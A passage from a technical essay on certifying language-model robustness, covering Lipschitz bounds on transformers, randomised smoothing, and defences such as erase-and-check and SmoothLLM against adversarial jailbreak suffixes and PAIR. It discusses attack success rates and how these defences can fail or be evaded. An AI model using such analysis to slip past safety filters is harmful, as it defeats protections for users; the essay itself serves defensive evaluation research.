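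One isolated failure can make this bound very poor. Suppose all 3,125 tests in five dimensions return 0, but an untested prompt 0.05 away from the nearest test fails every time. Every observed slope is 0, but L is at least 1/0.05 = 20. If the developer fixed the failure on that one prompt, L could drop to almost 0 without changing any test result. *Functions with average smoothness* (2020) makes the same point about functions in general: one pair of points can make L arbitrarily large even if the function is nearly constant everywhere else. It proposes using an average slope instead, which suits average-case claims but doesn't limit how much the function can change near a particular test.

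Tests can still refute a proposed L by finding two prompts with a slope steeper than L between them. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) sets the testing goal of finding such a pair in each of several regions of the input space. If the search finds none, L may be right, or the search may have missed a pair.

The same problem arises when measurements are noisy, as failure rates from repeated runs are. Keslin (2026) considered noisy measurements in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*. Unless the sample includes every point, the data can give only a lower confidence bound on L, not an upper bound. Keslin proved that the lower bound approaches the true constant as the number of sampled points grows without limit, but an evaluator with a finite sample can't tell how close it is.

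How quickly such estimates improve depends on how common steep pairs are. The method in *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) takes the largest observed slope and rounds it up to the next value on a preset scale. If 1 random pair in 100 is steep enough to give the right value, 600 random evaluations have at least a 95 per cent chance of finding it. But the evaluator doesn't know that share, and the paper shows that the number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with dimension, because close pairs become rarer. Failure probabilities differ by at most 1, so a slope above 10 requires two prompts less than 0.1 apart. In a 28-dimensional unit cube, two random prompts are that close about once in 10^20 pairs. An evaluator can create close pairs by slightly altering each tested prompt, but this helps only if one of the tested prompts is near the steep place.

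A more accurate estimate also requires many more tests. Under the worst-case bound in *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019), halving the permitted error in ten dimensions multiplies the number of random samples by about 500,000.

A method called CLEVER tries to estimate an image classifier's steepest slope statistically from the slopes observed. It samples the network's gradients (its slopes at single points) around an input, fits a distribution to the largest ones, and takes the upper end of that distribution as the local Lipschitz constant (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". His counterexample adds a staircase function in front of an ordinary, easily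 fooled network, which rounds each input value up to the next of 255 levels. The combined function is flat on every step, so the sampled gradients are all 0 and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust, although it is still very sensitive to its input. Replacing the jumps with steep ramps makes the function Lipschitz, but if the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will almost certainly miss them.

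Observed slopes sometimes come very close to L, but we can tell only if we already know L. Softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities, has a proven constant of exactly 1/2. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) reports sampled slopes as high as 0.4999 inside GPT-2 and 0.4995 inside Qwen3, but well below 0.5 at the outputs of an image classifier. Someone with only the image data would have underestimated softmax's constant.

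Papers on language models nevertheless use observed slopes to justify smoothness assumptions. *Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) assumes that small changes in a model's next-token probabilities don't cause large jumps in the value of what follows, and cites the slow variation in its samples as "direct empirical support". The samples are decent evidence about typical changes, but they don't limit the largest. Local slopes may be more useful for ranking prompts by sensitivity. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) uses gradients to derive an approximate limit on how far next-token log probabilities differ between prompts with the same meaning. This limit correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. The approximation treats the model as linear around each prompt, so it can't detect a sudden change further away.

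An upper bound on L therefore has to come from the network's weights and design, not from its responses. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to compute looser upper bounds.

### If prompts fill only part of the space

The exponential count covers the whole cube, but people's prompts may occupy only a low-dimensional part of it. The dimension of that part would then determine how the count grows. For instance, the diagonal of the 28-dimensional cube is a line of length 1 under the distance used here, so five tests cover it. Measured dimensions for language data range from about 2 to 28, so the worked example would require between 25 and 3.7 × 10^19 tests.

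This is a reasonable reply, but a low dimension alone doesn't guarantee a small number of tests. Dimension describes how quickly that number grows as the radius shrinks. A one-dimensional curve of length 1,000 needs about 5,000 tests if it winds through the cube with its strands well apart. The evaluator also has to test real prompts, and the centre of a cell may not correspond to any text. If the evaluator uses any available prompt in each cell instead, the cells must be half as wide, so that the ball around a prompt at one edge reaches the opposite edge. This raises the number of tests from 5^k to 10^k.

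The dimension may also differ from one part of the space to another. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) examined the vectors that four open models assign to single tokens. If these lay on a smooth surface, the number of neighbours around each token would grow with distance at a rate set by the surface's dimension. Many tokens did not fit this pattern, and the estimated dimension varied widely. Near the token "#" in GPT-2, for example, it was about 53. This evidence is indirect because the vectors represent single tokens, not whole prompts, but it is a reason to distrust one dimension figure for the whole space.

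Zhao, Huang and colleagues ran into these difficulties when they tried to test classifiers cell by cell in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021). They made the cells small enough that all inputs in one should have the same correct label, estimated the failure rate in each, and weighted it by how often users would send inputs from that cell. For two-dimensional inputs, they used 250 × 250 cells. For small photographs, they compressed the images to 16 dimensions and used cells 0.125 wide. Even if each dimension had a range of only 1, there would be 2.8 × 10^14 such cells. They evaluated the 23,000 cells that users would send inputs from most often.

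Compression made it easier to estimate which inputs were common, but Zhao and colleagues point out that it can't reduce the number of cells to evaluate, because small changes to an image are made to its original pixels. The same objection applies to compressing prompts into embeddings, which can miss a negation, for example. The evaluator therefore has to show that p varies slowly across whatever the compression discards.

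They suggest testing the most-used cells until these account for, say, 99 per cent of use, and counting every input in the rest as a failure. This is a sensible compromise, but it supports only an average-case claim, and the claimed failure rate can never be below 1 per cent. The cell size is also estimated from existing data. A follow-up, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), recommends monitoring it during operation and redrawing the cells if it changes significantly.

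Finally, the reply needs evidence that future prompts will stay in the part of the space that the tests covered. Aguilar Martín studied a program that predicts how a simulated cart moves but leaves out a wall. The acceptance test compared the program with the true simulation on random drives, which seldom reached the wall. The drives covered one region well enough to rule out an error of that size there for any functions with L up to 5.77. A planner that used the program to steer the cart made only 1.9 per cent of its queries in that region and drove into the wall in every episode.

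## What the transformer architecture guarantees

Test results can't give an upper limit on L, so the limit has to come from the model's weights and design. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers. Their central operation, *attention*, lets the model combine information from different parts of a prompt, and it is the hardest part to bound.

### Why attention has no Lipschitz constant

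A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In an attention layer, the new vector at each position is a weighted average of the vectors at all the positions it can see. In models that generate text, these are the position itself and the earlier ones. If the vectors are x₁ to xₙ, the output at position i is

V × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wᵢxᵢ),

where V is a matrix that training has set. To get the weights, the layer computes a score for each visible position by multiplying xᵢ with the vector there, after two other matrices have transformed them. Softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

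Attention computes a weighted average of vectors. This average would be very stable if the weights were fixed, but they depend on the vectors themselves. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention therefore has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

To see why, suppose each vector is a single number, the score is the product of two of these numbers, and a prompt has three tokens with the values 100, −100 and 0. At the last position all three scores are 0, so the weights are equal and the output is 0. Now raise the last value from 0 to 0.01. The scores become about 1, −1 and 0, the first token's weight rises to 67 per cent, and the output rises to 57.5, which is 5,750 times the change in the input. With 1,000 and −1,000 in place of 100 and −100, the slope at 0 would be 100 times steeper, and still larger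 values would increase it without limit.

Real models don't receive arbitrarily large inputs. Normalisation layers rescale the vectors before or after each attention layer, which keeps their size below a limit that depends only on the weights. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) adds that the set of possible inputs is finite in practice, so the theory loses little by covering only bounded inputs. This is a good answer to the claim that transformers have no Lipschitz constant. But Kim and colleagues point out that knowing a constant exists doesn't tell us how large it is, and an evaluator needs a small one.

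### Longer prompts weaken the bound

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2023), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, calculated how large the constant can be on bounded inputs. Let R be the length of the longest token vector, n the number of tokens, and A the matrix that produces the scores. Write ‖A‖ for the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. For the kind of attention that text generators use, the Lipschitz constant of one attention unit is at most

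√3 × ‖V‖ × √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n).

This limit grows with the square root of the prompt's length. For example, if ‖V‖ is 1 and ‖A‖R² is 100, the limit is about 1,700 for a prompt of 100 tokens and 17,000 for a prompt of 10,000 tokens.

The square root comes from adding up many small changes. Suppose every position puts nearly all its attention on the first token. Moving that token's vector by 0.01 then moves each of the n outputs by about 0.01. Castin and colleagues measure the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which gives about 0.01 × √n. The result therefore depends on how we measure distance, as it did for whole prompts. If we counted only the largest change at any one position, the result in this example would stay at about 0.01 however long the prompt was.

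No better growth rate is possible with their measure at realistic lengths. Castin and colleagues also proved a bound that doesn't grow with length, but it contains a term exponential in ‖A‖R². At the values they found in GPT-2 and BERT, two early transformers, that term alone exceeds 10^86.

*How Smooth Is Attention?* measured how steep attention was on passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. In BERT and an untrained GPT-2, the steepness grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, so attention was about twice as steep on a passage 16 times as long. On inputs built to be difficult, it grew with the square root, which would make it four times as steep for the same increase in length. In the trained GPT-2, steepness could grow faster than the square root even on ordinary text. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds the size of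 the token vectors fixed, because longer inputs also seemed to have larger vectors. These passages are very short by current standards, and the growth rates may not carry over to prompts of thousands of tokens.

### Bounds multiply through the layers

Two rules give a bound on the Lipschitz constant of a model's whole stack of layers. If one function feeds into another, their constants multiply. If a layer adds two functions together, their constants add.

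Both rules apply to the *residual connections* in a transformer, where a layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026) notes that if the added part has Lipschitz constant L, the combination has a constant of at most 1 + L. Even with L = 1, the bound doubles at every connection and reaches 2^24, or about 17 million, after 24 connections.

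Normalisation layers keep attention's inputs bounded, but they weaken the bound on how much the whole model can magnify a change. Each layer divides a vector by the spread of its numbers, with a tiny constant added to prevent division by zero. When the spread is close to zero, a small change in the vector becomes a large change in the result. If the constant is 0.00001 and sits inside a square root, as is usual, one layer can magnify a change about 316 times. Twenty-four such layers multiply the bound for the whole model by about 10^60.

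### A language model with a proven bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) built transformers without these problems and trained them under a strict limit in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*. They removed the normalisation layers and shrank the attention scores. They also replaced each residual sum with a weighted average, 23/24 of the input plus 1/24 of the layer's output, which keeps the bound at 1 if every layer's own constant is at most 1. After each training step, they reduced any weight matrix that stretched vectors by more than a chosen limit.

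They started with a small model, of about 2 million parameters, that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's works. With a proven bound below 2, it reached 60 per cent accuracy and had a lower prediction error than a published baseline, though they warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned.

They then trained models with 145 million parameters on internet text. The table gives the share of next tokens each model predicted correctly and its largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens. LipsFormer is an earlier transformer design that was also meant to have a Lipschitz bound.

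| Model | Proven bound | Accuracy | Largest internal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary baseline | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Weight limit 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| Weight limit 8 | 10^110 | 36.5% | 292 |
| LipsFormer | 10^130 | 30.1% | 61 |
| Weight limit 16, four times the training text | 10^264 | 39.5% | 160 |

Enforcing a Lipschitz bound of 10 cut accuracy nearly in half. The model matched the baseline only with a bound of 10^264, or a factor of about 10^11 for each of the 24 residual connections.

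These bounds apply to the scores from which the model computes its next-token probabilities. If we generously assume that they also hold for the failure probability, we can put them into the radius formula, m/L. With a margin of 0.1 and a bound of 10, a passed test covers every input within 0.01 of the tested one. Newhouse and colleagues measure distance by the largest change in any one token's vector, and they scale these vectors to a size of at most 1. The vectors of two unrelated tokens, at full size, are about 1.4 apart, so the radius is more than a hundred times too small to reach a prompt with one such token replaced. With a bound of 10^264, the radius is 10^−265. To cover a single replacement of this kind, L would have to be about 0.07.

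### The bound may be very loose

The figure of 10^264 is only an upper limit, and the true constant could be far lower, as Newhouse and colleagues point out. The largest value they saw inside the model was 160, so the model was operating very far from the worst case.

The Lipschitz constant of an attention layer depends on the size of its inputs, so calculating the bound requires first limiting how large those inputs could become. The calculation assumes that every layer stretches its input as much as its weights allow. If every matrix is at the limit of 16, the calculation must allow for internal values above 10^20 by the last layer. Attention multiplies such values together, which seems to account for most of the 10^264 in the bound.

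The number is almost certainly a huge overestimate, so it would be wrong to cite it as evidence that the model is unstable. But the measured activations can't replace it, because they show how large the internal values were on one batch of text, not how quickly those values change when the prompt does. A function that stays between −160 and 160 can still jump from one end of that range to the other. Other measurements have found stable regions inside trained networks, but those are also observations, not proofs.

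Constraining the weights may still make a network more stable in practice. Newhouse and colleagues compared two small image classifiers that were both about 45 per cent accurate, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,619. When they searched for damaging changes to the images, the constrained network's accuracy fell more slowly. This is a good reason to try such training, but an evaluator would have to measure the benefit separately for each language model.

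A tighter calculation could also lower the bound. Newhouse and colleagues mention existing methods for this and leave them to future work. But the bound would have to fall by about 265 orders of magnitude to cover even one replaced word.

### Work in 2026

No larger language model with a small proven bound seems to have appeared since. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) reports that no known transformer has been certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, an older design widely used for images. It describes several ways to make attention Lipschitz, including one by Kim and colleagues that bases the scores on the distance between two vectors instead of their product.

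In the paper's own small experiments on predicting characters, the best transformer with distance-based scores had an error of 1.008, compared with 1.017 for the best standard transformer. Forcing each attention layer's constant below 1 as well raised the best error to 1.029, and reaching it took 16 layers instead of 12. The bound for the distance-based version still grows with the length of the prompt.

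*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb, 2026) treats a transformer as a function of one token, the query, and the context around it. The paper presents a design whose Lipschitz constant in the query is at most 1, and proves that it can approximate any function that meets this condition and also has a bounded Lipschitz constant in the context. The design therefore does not rule out useful functions that are smooth in this sense. But changing a word elsewhere in the prompt changes the context, and the theory guarantees only a finite Lipschitz constant for such changes.

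Some researchers use Lipschitz constraints for purposes that don't require a proven bound on how the finished model responds to changes in a prompt. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), for example, uses a "Lipschitz-optimizer" to help language models learn impossible languages, which are artificial languages with rules unlike those of any human language.

### A guarantee for long prompts

A different kind of theorem applies to ordinary transformers without any special training. *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025) considers pairs of prompts with the same length and the same last token. It proves that for any tolerance ε > 0, there is a threshold δ > 0 such that if the two prompts differ in at most a share δ of their positions, the model's next-token probabilities differ by at most ε.

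The threshold depends on the model and on ε but not on prompt length, which makes the theorem much stronger than the trivial continuity of any program that reads text. Changing one token alters 10 per cent of a 10-token prompt but only 0.01 per cent of a 10,000-token prompt, so the theorem covers a one-token change if the prompt is long enough.

The proof uses the fact that attention takes averages. If no token's weight can be more than a fixed multiple of another's, a small share of changed tokens can contribute only a small share of the average. But early positions average over few tokens, so a changed first token may make up half of the second position's input. Pasten and colleagues showed that these badly affected positions are only a small share of a long prompt, so the next layer averages over them too.

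The theorem requires the model to use a bounded *positional encoding*, the numbers that indicate each token's position. The widely used rotary encoding qualifies, but a method that multiplies attention scores by the logarithm of the prompt's length does not. The prompts being compared must also end with the same token, which is easy to satisfy in a chat product because the software usually adds the same closing marker to every prompt. They must also be the same length, which is more restrictive because it excludes inserting a word such as "not".

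The proof's main weakness is that it shows a threshold exists without calculating it, and the threshold could be tiny. Suppose attention scores range from −10 to 10. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, so one token can have about 485 million (e^20) times the weight of another. A single changed token in a 1,000-token prompt could then receive more than 99.99 per cent of the attention. The averaging argument would limit its influence only in prompts of many millions of tokens. Attention is meant to allow this concentration, because a single word in a long prompt can be the one that matters.

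Pasten and colleagues tested whether the effect appears at realistic lengths. They gave several models a string of 190 zeros and an instruction to complete the sequence with 0s and 1s. They then changed zeros at random positions to ones, always leaving the last zero alone, and repeated this 100 times for each number of changes. With one change, no model ever predicted a different next token. With nine changes, about 5 per cent of the string, nearly all the models still predicted 0 every time. Changes had the most effect near the end of the string and almost none near the beginning.

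This agrees with the theorem, but 190 zeros is about the easiest case possible, since a stray 1 among so many zeros gives little reason to predict anything but another zero. A better test is one where a single token should change the answer. In one such test, models saw 100 Python functions, each in a correct version and in a version where one changed token caused a syntax error, and had to say whether the code would compile. Llama 3 8B gave different answers to the two versions in only 21 per cent of cases, and Microsoft's phi-4 never did. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did much better but still missed at least 20 per cent. All these models are now old.

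Pasten and colleagues attribute these errors to continuity. They may be partly right, but a model that is bad at finding syntax errors would produce the same results. Larger models in the Gemma 3 family changed their answers more often than smaller ones, which suggests that skill accounts for at least some of the difference. In either case, the models kept their answers when they should have changed them, as did the models that kept solving an exercise after its instructions had changed.

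The theorem implies that some mistakes are unavoidable. Any model that meets its conditions and confidently continues an endless string of zeros must wrongly continue some strings that have a 1 at regular, widely spaced intervals, because they are too similar to the string of zeros. In the experiments, Llama 2 7B continued such patterns correctly only up to a certain spacing, which increased when the prompt contained more repetitions. An evaluator who relies on this kind of smoothness in long prompts should therefore expect it to cause some wrong answers.

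### From one token to a whole response

The theorem is about the next token, but an evaluator judges a whole response. Small differences can accumulate as the model generates it.

Suppose two prompts x and y give slightly different next-token probabilities. Measure the difference by *total variation*, the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to any set of tokens. Assume it is at most 0.001 at every step, as long as the two responses have been identical so far. We can then imagine generating both responses together, with the random choices arranged so that they pick the same token as often as possible. The chance that they separate at any given step is at most 0.001. Over 500 tokens, the chance that they ever separate is at most

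500 × 0.001 = 0.5.

Identical responses receive the same verdict. The failure probabilities p(x) and p(y) can therefore differ by at most 0.5. The exact limit is slightly lower because responses can separate only once. They stay identical with a probability of at least 0.999^500, or 61 per cent, so p(x) and p(y) can differ by at most 0.39.

A difference this large can occur. Suppose a response fails if it contains a certain single-token word. With prompt x the model never produces that word, but with prompt y it does so with probability 0.001 at each step. The next-token probabilities are almost the same throughout, but p(x) is 0 and p(y) is 0.39.

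If we bound the total difference by adding up the differences per token, keeping it within 0.1 requires a difference of at most 0.0002 per token for a 500-token response, and 0.00002 for a 5,000-token response. The limit is even lower for models that reason at length before they answer, because their reasoning tokens also count.

Pasten and colleagues' theorem can be extended to a response. Adding the same partial response to both prompts keeps their lengths equal and their last tokens the same, and the changed tokens become a smaller share of the text. So prompts that start within the threshold stay within it. But the theorem limits the difference for each token in the vocabulary separately, and small differences across 50,000 tokens can add up to a large total variation. To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.001, ε would have to be about 0.00000004. The theorem provides a threshold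 for that value too, but it may apply only to prompts far longer than anyone writes.

Temperature also affects how much a small change in the model's scores can change its token probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* gives the Lipschitz constant as 1 divided by twice the temperature, so it is 1/2 at the usual temperature of 1 and 5 at a temperature of 0.1. At temperature 0 there is no finite constant, because the model always picks the token with the highest score. If the top two tokens are almost tied, a tiny change in the prompt can reverse their order. When one of them begins a refusal and the other begins a harmful answer, the failure probability can jump from 0 to 1 even though the scores have hardly changed.

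## Certificates that cover every small edit of a prompt

The limits that researchers can prove for an ordinary transformer are far too weak to cover even one replaced word. Another approach, *randomised smoothing*, leaves the model unchanged and builds a more stable system around it, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a vote. A proof gives a *certified radius*, the distance around the input within which no change can alter the system's verdict.

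### A vote over noisy images

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out the guarantee for images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Their system adds random noise to every pixel, runs an ordinary classifier on the result, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. It then returns the most common label.

Suppose there are only two labels, the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share p_A of the noisy copies get the winning label. The certified radius is then

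R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For a share of 95 per cent it gives 1.645, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.82. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 here, and distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A radius of 0.82 would let someone change 1,000 pixel values by about 6 or 7 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

The proof works because moving an image slightly moves its cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap heavily. The classifier gives each noisy copy the same label as before, and only the frequency of each copy changes. In the worst case, the 5 per cent of copies with the losing label are the ones whose frequency grows by the largest factor. Cohen and colleagues calculated how far the winning share can fall in that case. In the example, moving the image by 0.5 can reduce the share from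 95 to 74 per cent, and it can't reach 50 per cent until the distance is 0.82.

The classifier itself doesn't need to be smooth, because the averaging supplies the smoothness. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result showing that the winning share, once Φ⁻¹ converts it into standard deviations, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any classifier. An evaluator can therefore bound L for the averaged network even if they couldn't find it for the original.

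Certification takes a lot of computation and lowers accuracy. Nobody can calculate the winning share exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying too large a radius. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, this took 110 seconds per image. With σ = 0.25, the system labelled 67 per cent of the photographs correctly, and 49 per cent had both the correct label and a certified radius of at least 0.5. Certifying a radius of 3 required much stronger noise, σ = 1, which reduced accuracy to 44 per cent. Only 12 per cent of photographs then had both the correct label and a radius that large.

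### Hiding most of the prompt

A system can hide words at random, although it can't add a little noise to them. Suppose it makes many copies of a harmful request, replacing each token with a blank 90 per cent of the time, and a model refuses 95 per cent of the copies. An attacker then replaces five tokens of the original request.

The chance that a copy hides all five replaced tokens is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. The system could have made the same copy from the original request, so it gets the same verdict. In the other 41 per cent of copies at least one new token is visible, and in the worst case the model complies with all of them. The share of refusals can therefore fall by at most 41 points, from 95 to 54 per cent, which is still a majority. With six replaced tokens it could fall by 1 − 0.9^6, or 47 points, to 48 per cent. The verdict might still stay the same, but the proof no longer guarantees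 it.

*Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proves this formula and shows that no method can guarantee more from the 95 per cent alone. A larger radius therefore requires hiding more tokens or knowing more about the model. Hiding 90 per cent of the tokens can never certify more than six replacements, even when the vote is unanimous. Hiding half of them can't certify any, because a single new token would be visible in half the copies and could produce a tie.

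A 95 per cent vote is hard to reach on short prompts. If a request has 20 tokens, 39 per cent of its copies will have at most one token left, and the model would have to refuse at least 87 per cent of those. It would probably refuse many nearly empty copies of harmless requests too, since a lone "how" or "the" gives little sign of whether the original request was harmful.

A certificate based on replacing tokens with blanks covers only substitutions. In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) deleted elements instead, and proved that the resulting certificate covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions. Their formula also gives a radius of five for a 90 per cent deletion rate and a 95 per cent vote, so the certificate would cover the insertion of "not".

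Huang and colleagues applied the method to detecting malicious software. Their system classified 91 per cent of files correctly with a certified radius of 128 bytes, using about a thousand runs of the model. By their formula, an ordinary majority vote can reach that radius only by deleting more than 99 per cent of each file. That would leave thousands of bytes of a million-byte program, but usually nothing of a 50-word prompt.

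The radii for language models are much smaller. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o as a safety detector, which judges whether a request is harmful, and replaced tokens at random instead of hiding them. The certified radius averaged 2.02 tokens across a standard set of harmful requests. A detector based on Llama 3 8B averaged 6.41, but only against substitutions in a region added to the prompt.

The hiding argument also bounds the failure probability itself. If the system answers one random copy instead of voting, changing d tokens changes its failure probability by at most 1 − 0.9^d, which is never more than 0.1 × d. So L is provably at most 0.1 per changed token for exactly the quantity an evaluator cares about. If the failure probability at a tested prompt is 0 and the tolerance is 0.1, the test covers one changed token. Covering five would require keeping only 2 per cent of the prompt. Voting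 covers more changed tokens with the same copies because refusals only have to stay above half.

### A text classifier with a Lipschitz constant of 1

In *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) built the limit into the classifier, as other researchers did for small transformers, instead of using random copies. Unlike those researchers, they measured distance directly as the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced.

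Their networks have a single convolutional layer, which applies the same weights to every run of 5 or 10 neighbouring characters. One edited character can affect only the few runs that contain it, so its greatest possible effect is easy to calculate. Abad Rocamora and colleagues calculated this maximum for each layer and divided the layer's output by it, so each edit changes the gap between any two classes' scores by at most 1. If the winning class leads by 2.7, no two edits can change the prediction.

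The table shows the versions that did best at two edits. "Proven" means the classifier was right and the calculation guaranteed it would stay right. For one edit, the researchers also found the true figure by trying every possible edit of each text.

| Task | Accuracy | True figure, 1 edit | Proven, 1 edit | Proven, 2 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG-News) | 74.80% | 62.07% | 38.80% | 13.93% |
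| Film reviews, short (SST-2) | 69.69% | 45.22% | 18.69% | 1.83% |
| Film reviews, long (IMDB) | 69.57% | 61.00% | 28.73% | 6.80% |
| Fake news (50 articles) | 98.00% | 92.00% | 91.33% | 75.33% |

The two one-edit figures differ because the proof is loose. On news topics, for instance, the classifier withstood every possible single edit for 62 per cent of the texts, but the calculation could prove this for only 39 per cent. However, the calculation took about a hundredth of a second per news text, whereas trying all the edits, up to 85,686 of them, took 29 seconds. Trying every pair of edits would take unreasonably long.

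Building in the limit greatly reduced accuracy. With ordinary training, the same kind of network scored 86.1 per cent on a validation set of short film reviews, but its Lipschitz bound was about 450 and the calculation certified none of the reviews. With the limit built in, the network scored 65.6 per cent and the calculation certified 10.7 per cent of the reviews. Always giving the same answer would have scored 55.7 per cent.

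The method doesn't extend to today's language models. Attention has no Lipschitz constant unless its inputs are bounded. Abad Rocamora and colleagues point to a second obstacle, the tokeniser, which groups characters into tokens before the network receives them. Changing one character can change that grouping, and nobody has a method for bounding the effect.

### Defences against added text

The first guarantees for chat models dealt with a narrower threat, the adversarial suffix, which is a string found by automated search that an attacker adds to the end of a request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) introduced one of these guarantees with a method called erase-and-check. The method erases tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, runs a safety filter on every shortened version, and refuses if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens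 to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The filter therefore catches the attack whenever it would have caught the original request, regardless of which tokens the attacker added.

This guarantee holds however the attacker chose the suffix. But covering a 20-token suffix takes 21 runs of the filter, and if the attacker can scatter tokens through the prompt, allowing for just three in a 50-token prompt takes 20,876 runs. The paper gives running time as the main limitation and reports that accuracy on safe prompts also falls as the method erases more, because each extra version is another chance of a false alarm. A filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless texts would flag about 19 per cent of harmless prompts if each prompt went through 21 independent checks.

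Some of these false alarms are unavoidable. Erasing the last two words of "How do I kill a person in Minecraft?" leaves a question that the filter ought to flag. A system that guarantees it will refuse a harmful request whatever ending is added must also refuse requests whose endings make them harmless.

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses voting instead. It makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes a percentage of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge labels each response as harmful or not, and the system returns one of the responses with the majority label.

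The changes affected only 5 to 20 per cent of the characters, so that the model could still read the prompt. The hiding argument gives no certificate at that level, because most of an attacker's characters remain unchanged in every copy. Robey and colleagues therefore had to assume that the attacker's suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that it works if fewer than k of its characters change and fails if k or more do. Given k, they could calculate the chance that the attack fails on most copies.

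They had good evidence that suffixes are fragile. Unaltered suffixes succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to Vicuna, an early open chat model, and on 51 per cent of requests to Llama 2. Randomly changing a tenth of the suffix's characters reduced success to below 1 per cent for at least one way of making the changes, though the paper's text and a figure caption are inconsistent about which.

This fragility helps the defence but makes extrapolation harder. Vicuna's suffixes averaged 106 characters, so changing roughly 11 characters lowered the average failure probability by about 0.97. The undefended model's Lipschitz constant must therefore be at least about 0.09 per character. With a margin of 0.1, a test of that model could cover at most one changed character.

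The vote also made the models less useful. With 20 copies and 5 per cent of the characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a set of questions about everyday physical tasks fell from 76.7 to 70.3 per cent, and Vicuna's fell from 77.4 to 71.9. With only a few copies, changing 20 per cent of the characters sometimes gave a higher measured rate of harmful responses than changing fewer. According to Robey and colleagues, this happened because the models often replied that the prompt was a series of unrelated words and symbols, and some judges counted that reply as a successful attack.

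### Suffixes don't fail all at once

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the k-unstable assumption by changing increasing numbers of characters in attack prompts for Llama 2 and Vicuna, using the versions with 7 billion parameters. If the assumption held, attack success would drop to zero at some point. Instead it decayed exponentially and levelled off above zero. For suffixes on Llama 2 with k randomly chosen characters replaced, the fitted curve was

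success rate = 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

This gives 31 per cent with no characters changed, 5.8 per cent with five, 4.4 per cent with six and 2.0 per cent with ten. The figure never falls below 1.3 per cent, however many characters change.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that after k or more changes an attack still succeeds with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.05 the curve gives k = 6. In their example, a 240-character prompt includes a 100-character suffix, and the system changes 24 characters in each copy. There is a 97.8 per cent chance that at least six of those changes fall in the suffix, so each copy is harmless with a probability of at least 0.978 × 0.95, or about 93 per cent. They recommended ten copies for a 95 per cent chance of blocking the attack, but two are enough by their formula because a tie counts as safe. With ten, the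 vote would fail about once in 50,000 attacks.

That last figure is not believable, because the fitted curve is an average over many attack prompts and the calculation needs ε to hold for each suffix separately. Suppose 5 per cent of suffixes survive any six changes and the rest never do. The average is still 5 per cent, but the defence fails on one attack in 20 however many copies it takes. The voting formula gives the same result here as it would if every suffix had a 5 per cent chance of surviving on each copy. An evaluator would have to measure the success rate separately for each suffix.

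The result also depends on the kind of change and the kind of attack. When the system replaced a continuous block of characters, the curve for Llama 2 levelled off at 4.3 per cent, and getting below 5 per cent would take a block of 28 characters. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also tried PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites a request to make it more persuasive. Its success generally decayed more slowly and levelled off higher, as one would expect, since a persuasive paragraph with a few typing errors is still persuasive. Both models are old, and the fitted numbers may not apply to any current model. An attacker who knows about the defence could also search for suffixes that survive random changes. Robey and colleagues tried one such attack and found it no stronger than the ordinary kind, but this doesn't rule out other search methods.

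### A 2026 claim of much larger radii

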